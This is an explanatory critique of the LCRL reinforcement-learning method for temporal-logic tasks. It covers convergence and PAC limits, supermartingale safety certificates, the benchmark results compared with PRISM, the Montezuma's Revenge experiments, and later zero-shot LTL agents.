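Even when the solution is unique, an algorithm may not reach it. Xuan and Wang (2024), in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, prove that repeated updates from zero do converge to the correct values. A single update may not reduce the error, but a long enough series always does, because the discount at accepting states spreads to the states that lead to them. Their bound on the speed is extremely loose. If the smallest transition probability is 1/15, as on the slippery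 floor, ten non-accepting states can still lead to success, and η = 0.99, the bound guarantees only that the error halves within about 4 × 10¹⁴ updates. The proof also doesn't cover Q-learning, because it assumes that the transition probabilities are known and the policy is fixed.

Q-learning can go wrong even when it starts from zero. Suppose a robot can step between two neutral cells, $x$ and $y$, without slipping, and an exit from $x$ leads to success half the time and to a dead end otherwise. The robot has already learned that success is worth 1. The learning rate for each action in a cell is 1 on the first try, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third, and so on, which is a standard schedule.

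If the robot's first attempt at the exit succeeds, the exit gets the value 1. The robot then steps from $y$ to $x$ and back, and both steps also get the value 1. Later attempts bring the exit's value down to 0.5, but each step's value depends on the other's, so both stay at 1. Under the learned policy, the robot walks between $x$ and $y$ forever, so its probability of success is 0 even though the certificate is 1.

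Chang and Bansal prove that undiscounted Q-learning converges for tasks of the form "reach $b$" when the MDP has no such loop, or more precisely, no end component (a region where the agent can choose to stay forever) before the run ends. Each exact update then shrinks a suitably weighted error, as discounting would. It multiplies the error by at most $1-1/T$, where $T$ is the longest expected time to the end of the run from any state under any policy.

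On the slippery floor, the condition holds for "reach $b$", because slips will eventually carry the robot to $b$ whatever it does. On a grid without slips, the condition usually fails. One can merge each end component into a single state beforehand, as Chang and Bansal did for three of their nine benchmarks, but that requires knowing which transitions are possible. They describe handling arbitrary MDPs as the most pressing next step.

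Chang and Bansal also explain why ordinary discounting does not solve the problem. They cite a result from *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Alur, Bansal and colleagues, that no translation of reachability into ordinary discounted rewards always preserves the optimal policy. LCRL avoids this obstacle by leaving unrewarded moves undiscounted, but as a result the standard convergence proof does not apply to it.

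### No error bound after a finite number of samples

Even where Q-learning converges, it does so only in the limit. The article's algorithm runs "while Q is not converged", but no test on a finite amount of data can confirm convergence. A user would like a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, which gives in advance a number of samples after which the policy is very likely to be close to the best one, whatever the transition probabilities.

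Yang, Littman and Carbin prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) that no learning algorithm can give this guarantee for any infinite-horizon formula. These are formulas whose truth cannot always be decided within a fixed number of steps, such as "eventually $b$" and "never $u$". The guarantee is possible for finite-horizon formulas, such as "reach $b$ within 20 steps".

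The difficulty arises if one floor is perfectly safe and each move on another has a one in 100 million chance of sliding the robot into $u$. A robot that makes a million moves on the risky floor has a 99% chance of avoiding $u$, in which case its data look the same as data from the safe floor. But the probability of avoiding $u$ forever is 1 on the safe floor and 0 on the risky one. A longer trial doesn't solve the problem, because the risk could be smaller still. Chang and Bansal note that the PAC results for restricted classes of tasks depend on a quantity that the agent cannot observe, such as the smallest transition probability.

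Even the result in the limit does not apply to the neural versions of LCRL. In a remark after Theorem 1, Hasanbeig and colleagues write that convergence guarantees for such methods "are not well developed", and they treat the distance from the optimal policy as out of scope. The article's conclusion repeats the guarantee without this restriction. No version of LCRL guarantees safety during training.

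### Three kinds of certificate

In the 2020 preprint, the certificate was a separate calculation for finite MDPs. The agent counted how often it took action $a$ in state $s$ and how often it then arrived in $s'$, and divided to estimate the transition probability $\bar P(s,a,s')$. Each product state also had an estimated probability of success, which started at 0 in the automaton's dead ends and at 1 everywhere else. After every move, the agent replaced the estimate for the current state with

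$$\max_{a}\sum_{s'}\bar P(s,a,s')\,PSP(s'),$$

where $PSP$ is the preprint's name for the estimate. Hasanbeig and colleagues state that the underlying equation has a single solution, but setting every estimate to 0 solves it, and so does setting every estimate to 1.

Suppose the task is to reach $b$ and the robot falls into a pit with no exit. The automaton's state does not rule out satisfying the formula, so the estimate for the pit starts at 1. The pit leads only to itself, so the estimate stays at 1 even though the robot can no longer reach $b$.

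The 2023 article takes the probability from the value function instead of using the counts. With values initialised to zero, this gives the pit its correct value of 0. The user still receives only a number, with no evidence that someone else could check. Anyone who doubts it has to test the policy or analyse a model of the environment.

A certificate in the stricter sense is a proof that others can verify, whoever or whatever produced it. One kind, on which Abate has worked since, uses a supermartingale, a quantity that never rises on average from one step to the next. To bound the risk of ever entering $u$, one looks for a function $h$ that is never negative, is at least 1 on $u$, and satisfies

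$$\sum_{s'}P(s,\pi(s),s')\,h(s')\le h(s)$$

in every other state. The probability of ever entering $u$ from $s$ is then at most $h(s)$.

Suppose the robot crosses once from $a$ to $b$ and then stops. Let $h$ be 0.01 at $a$, 0 at $b$ and 1 at $u$. The average after one move is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01, so the condition holds and the risk is at most 1%. If the robot keeps crossing forever, $h$ must be at least 1 at both $a$ and $b$ to meet the condition, which rules out the kind of false assurance in the table. In 2024 Abate, Mirco Giacobbe and Diptarko Roy extended supermartingale certificates to omega-regular tasks, and so to all of LTL.

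*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Abate, proposes proof of this kind as a general standard for AI systems. Its framework has a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. LCRL has a specification, the LTL formula, but assumes the environment is completely unknown. Checking the inequality for $h$ requires the transition probabilities, or at least reliable bounds on them, and the guarantee depends on their accuracy. If the real risk per crossing is 2%, a flawless proof that assumes 1% gives the wrong bound.

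## What the experiments measured

Hasanbeig and colleagues tested LCRL on 29 simulated tasks and trained the agent ten times on each. In 22 of the tasks, the states and actions are finite and the agent learned with a table. The other seven have continuous states and needed neural networks.

Most of the finite tasks take place on grids. Seven use a Minecraft-like world of 100 cells. In one of them, the agent has to collect wood, grass and iron in that order, then go to a crafting table. Six use slippery grids of 120, 400 or 1,600 cells, where the agent must reach one region or visit four in a fixed order. Six more tasks, on "frozen lake" grids of the same sizes, are similar, but the four-region ones add unsafe areas. On a five-by-five grid, a robot has to keep visiting areas A and B forever without entering C. In the last two finite tasks, Pacman has to eat two pieces of food, in either order,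 without touching a ghost.

### Learned estimates and exact probabilities

For 20 of these tasks, the authors could compare the learned certificate with the result from PRISM, a model checker that calculates the highest possible satisfaction probability from a complete model of the environment. The agent never sees this model. PRISM ran out of time on both Pacman boards. The table shows selected results, with the number of episodes the agent needed with each type of automaton.

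| Task | States | Learned estimate | PRISM | Episodes, LDGBA | Episodes, DRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft, four stages | 100 | 0.993 ± 0.007 | 1 | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Visit A and B forever | 25 | 0.994 ± 0.006 | 1 | 500 | 1,000 |
| frozen-lake-4 | 120 | 0.846 ± 0.135 | 0.9728 | 2,000 | 9,000 |
| frozen-lake-5 | 400 | 0.735 ± 0.235 | 0.9722 | 7,000 | timed out |
| frozen-lake-6 | 1,600 | 0.947 ± 0.011 | 0.9467 | 5,000 | timed out |
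| Pacman, small | 729,000 | 0.290 ± 0.035 | timed out | 80,000 | 400,000 |
| Pacman, large | 4,251,000 | 0.282 ± 0.049 | timed out | 180,000 | timed out |
| Cart-pole | continuous | none | none | 100 | 420 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | continuous | none | none | 400,000 | timed out |

Sixteen of the 20 estimates are within 0.03 of PRISM's value. The two large gaps, on frozen-lake-4 and frozen-lake-5, suggest that the agent had not finished learning. The certificate's built-in error always raises the estimate, but values that start at zero stay too low until the reward at the end of the task has spread back to the starting cell.

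The learning rate may also have contributed. The article lists a rate of 0.9 for every Q-learning task. If it stayed at 0.9 throughout training, one slip into an unsafe cell would cut an action's value from 1 to 0.1, and the next safe attempt would raise it to 0.91. The values would keep jumping like this however long training lasted. None of this explains why the agent did so much better on frozen-lake-6, which is four times the size of frozen-lake-5.

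According to the article, the ± figures are standard errors over the ten runs. The figure for frozen-lake-5 is too large to be a standard error if the estimates are between 0 and 1, because ten such numbers with a mean of 0.735 have a standard error of at most 0.147. The ± figures may be standard deviations or ranges. Either way, the runs on this task differed widely.

The comparison with PRISM is also an easy test. In 14 of the 20 tasks the true probability is 1, and in the other six it is at least 0.9467. A program that always output 0.98, without any learning, would have been within 0.034 of the truth. Pacman is the only game or grid where the estimate is far from 1, and there the win rate of the best possible policy is unknown. Ordinary Q-learning, which had no automaton to track what Pacman had eaten, found no winning policy.

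These tasks also do not show whether the certificate's upward error on endless tasks matters in practice. Of the 20 tasks with a PRISM value, only the five-by-five grid is endless, and its true probability is 1, so an overestimate could not show up.

### Testing the policy itself

The article's main results report only the learned estimate, which is not the same as the policy's actual success rate. Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, criticise this kind of indirect evaluation in earlier work on LTL. They instead use PRISM, which Kwiatkowska helped to develop, to calculate the probability that the learned policy satisfies the formula.

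Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2022) report the one direct test of LCRL policies on a grid in *LCRL*, the paper that introduced the software. They used frozen-lake-1, where the task is to reach a region. They trained ten agents for each combination of five values of η and five learning rates, and ran each agent 100 times. The agents succeeded in 95.7% of runs, while the best possible policy would succeed in 99.83%. Success rates for individual combinations ranged from 88.9% to 99.5%, with no clear trend for either η or the learning rate.

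The authors take this as evidence that LCRL doesn't need careful tuning. But the theory already predicts the result for η, because η doesn't affect which policy is best when the task is only to reach a region. An endless task would have been a better test of whether η needs tuning.

### How much the LDGBA saved

Hasanbeig and colleagues also ran the same learner with a deterministic Rabin automaton instead of an LDGBA. In the 24 tasks where both versions finished, the Rabin version needed 1.7 to 5 times as many episodes. The ratio was smallest when the agent only had to reach one region of a slippery grid, and largest on the small Pacman board. In the other five tasks, the Rabin version timed out.

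The authors attribute the saving to the smaller automaton, but size may not explain all of it. The LDGBA for "reach this region" has two states, no jumps and one accepting set, so it is already a Rabin automaton with the accepting set as $G$ and an empty $B$. The Rabin version therefore didn't need a larger automaton, yet on the slippery grids it took about 1.7 times as many episodes. Either the translation program produced a needlessly large automaton or the two versions differed in some other way, such as the reward. The article doesn't give the sizes of the Rabin automata, the reward used with them or the test for convergence.

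An appendix reports a larger difference on the five-by-five grid. LCRL needed 50 iterations and 75 product states, while the 2014 algorithm of Sadigh and colleagues needed 600 iterations and 150 product states. This 12-fold difference in iterations is probably the source of the "one order of magnitude" improvement in the abstract of the 2020 preprint. But the two algorithms differ in more than the automaton. When the authors ran their own learner on this task with both automata, the difference was twofold (500 episodes against 1,000).

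The meaning of "iteration" is also unclear here. In the article's Q-learning algorithm, an iteration is a single move, and 50 moves are too few to try each of the 300 pairs of product state and action even once.

The main results don't compare LCRL with other model-free methods for LTL, such as the one from Hahn's group. By 2023 there were several, with different rewards and discounting rules. The experiments therefore support using an LDGBA over a Rabin automaton within LCRL, but they don't show whether the accepting frontier is a better reward than those used by the other methods.

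### Rovers and a balancing pole

PRISM could not provide a reference value for the continuous tasks. The article gives learned estimates of 0.991 and 0.992 for the two Mars rover tasks that have only five actions. It gives neither an estimate nor a success rate for the three rover tasks with continuous actions or for the cart-pole.

The hardest rover task has twelve targets, which the rover must visit in order while avoiding unsafe ground. Training took 17,000 episodes and five hours. The cart-pole agent must keep a pole upright on a moving cart, keep returning to a yellow and a green part of the track forever, and stay out of the red parts. It converged after 100 episodes, in about a minute. The evidence for convergence is learning curves from ten runs, which show rising reward but not how often the agent satisfies the formula.

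Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate could have measured the rover's success rate by running the trained policy many times and counting the successes. A thousand runs would estimate the rate to within about three percentage points. Hasanbeig and colleagues had done this on a smaller scale in the 2020 preprint, where they tested rovers with five actions on two maps of Martian canyons, with 100 runs each. On the second map, the neural version of LCRL reached a 98% success rate from 2,680 samples, while a method that divided the map into fine cells needed 8,040 samples for the same rate. A third method, fitted value iteration, reached 97% and trained in about two seconds instead of 166. But it used 25,000 samples and had to be able to sample the outcome of any action from any chosen state, which a real rover cannot do.

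### Montezuma's Revenge

In the first room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs down a ladder, jumps over a rolling skull, picks up a key and climbs back up to open a door. Random play almost never gets that far. The original deep Q-network, which learned many Atari games from the screen image and the score, averaged zero points on this one.

For the 2020 preprint, Hasanbeig and colleagues simplified the room enough to store the agent's learned values in a table. They located the objects in the image, which left just over 700,000 states, and kept only the six of the game's 18 actions that have any effect there. They modelled the skull separately as a cycle of positions. Whenever the agent learned a higher value for an action at one skull position, the program copied it to the others, so the agent did not have to relearn the room for each. The agent opened the door after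 10,000 episodes and more than a day of training.

With $k$ for the key, $d$ for the door and $s$ for the skull, the formula was

$$\Diamond(k\wedge\Diamond d)\wedge\Box(d\to\Box d)\wedge\Box(s\to\Box s),$$

where the arrow means "if … then". The first part requires the key and then the door. The second requires the agent to stay at the door once it is there. The third requires a run that touches the skull to stay there, which rules out reaching the door afterwards. The formula thus contains the order of the steps and the danger from the skull, and the automaton's state records whether the agent has the key. The score is only a running total of points. It contains no plan, and it stays at zero until the agent does something that earns points.

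Still, the formula doesn't make the first success easier to find. Under LCRL's reward rule, a task of this form has one accepting set, so the agent gets no reward for the key and has to find the whole route to the door by exploration before it gets any. The simplifications probably helped a good deal with this.

The 2023 version drops much of this help. Hasanbeig and colleagues used a deep Q-network, all 18 actions and a continuous state space. Training took 400,000 episodes and more than 4,000 minutes, or nearly three days. The automaton has seven states instead of four, so the new formula may split the route into more stages. The article doesn't print that formula, and its methods sections don't describe the deep Q-network version. The article shows an image of the agent unlocking a door as evidence of success, but gives no success rate or average score.

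A later paper, *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025), addresses specifications that give the learner too little guidance. It presents AutoSpec, a program for specifications written in SpectRL, a fragment of LTL. AutoSpec finds the step of a task at which learning fails and refines the specification there, for example by adding a waypoint. Any run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original.

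### Which benchmarks were new

Of the article's 29 tasks, 27 had already appeared a year earlier in the software paper by Hasanbeig and colleagues, with identical estimates, PRISM values and training times. The article nevertheless describes its experiments as a "unique set". It adds the rover task with twelve targets, Montezuma's Revenge and the episode counts for the Rabin automata, so the new evidence is mostly about the choice of automaton.

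### One agent for many formulas

LCRL has to train a new agent for every formula. Much of the recent work tries to train one agent that can follow formulas it wasn't trained on. Abate co-authored two such systems. He and Mathias Jackermeier presented the first, DeepLTL, at ICLR in 2025. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate, 2025), an ICML workshop paper, presented its successor, LTL-GNN.

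Both systems translate a new formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and search it for paths that lead to acceptance. Each step on a path has a condition to reach and a condition to avoid. A neural network takes the whole sequence of these conditions and the state of the environment as input and chooses the actions. If there are several paths, the agent follows the one with the highest learned value. The agent trains on increasingly hard sequences and receives a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for meeting a condition it should have avoided.

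DeepLTL represents each condition as a set of label combinations, which works less well when many labels can be true at once. LTL-GNN turns the set into a short logical expression, such as "queen and not knight", and encodes it with a graph neural network. This makes an agent that has learned "queen" and "rook" separately more likely to handle "queen and rook".

Giuri and colleagues compared DeepLTL and LTL-GNN on a chessboard where the agent is a white king and each square carries the label of every black piece that stands on it or attacks it. They trained each system five times, for 15 million steps. On seven sets of finite tasks, DeepLTL succeeded in 67.1% to 99.1% of attempts and LTL-GNN in 74.3% to 99.3%. LTL-GNN did better on six of the seven sets, and its largest gain was from 68.8% to 82.6%.

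The results on endless tasks were much less stable. LTL-GNN had a higher success rate than DeepLTL on two of the three sets (86.0% against 40.0%, and 76.7% against 35.7%), while DeepLTL was slightly ahead on the third (95.7% against 92.8%). DeepLTL's 40.0% has a standard deviation of 49.0 points over the five training runs, which is consistent with two runs that always succeeded and three that never did. An average over so few runs is a poor guide to how a single trained agent will perform.

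Unlike the main LCRL results, these tests count successes directly and compare competing methods on the same tasks. But they include no exact reference value, and the agent doesn't output a certificate.

Other researchers still learn one formula at a time but try to do it from less experience. Shao and Kwiatkowska add a counter of accepting visits to the product state and use what they call counterfactual imagining. The robot's movement doesn't depend on the automaton's state, so the program can take one real move, work out what it would have meant at other stages of the task, and learn from those cases too. In his Oxford thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2025), Shao reports better sample efficiency than existing methods, with tests on a frozen lake, an office grid and a small MDP with a probabilistic gate.
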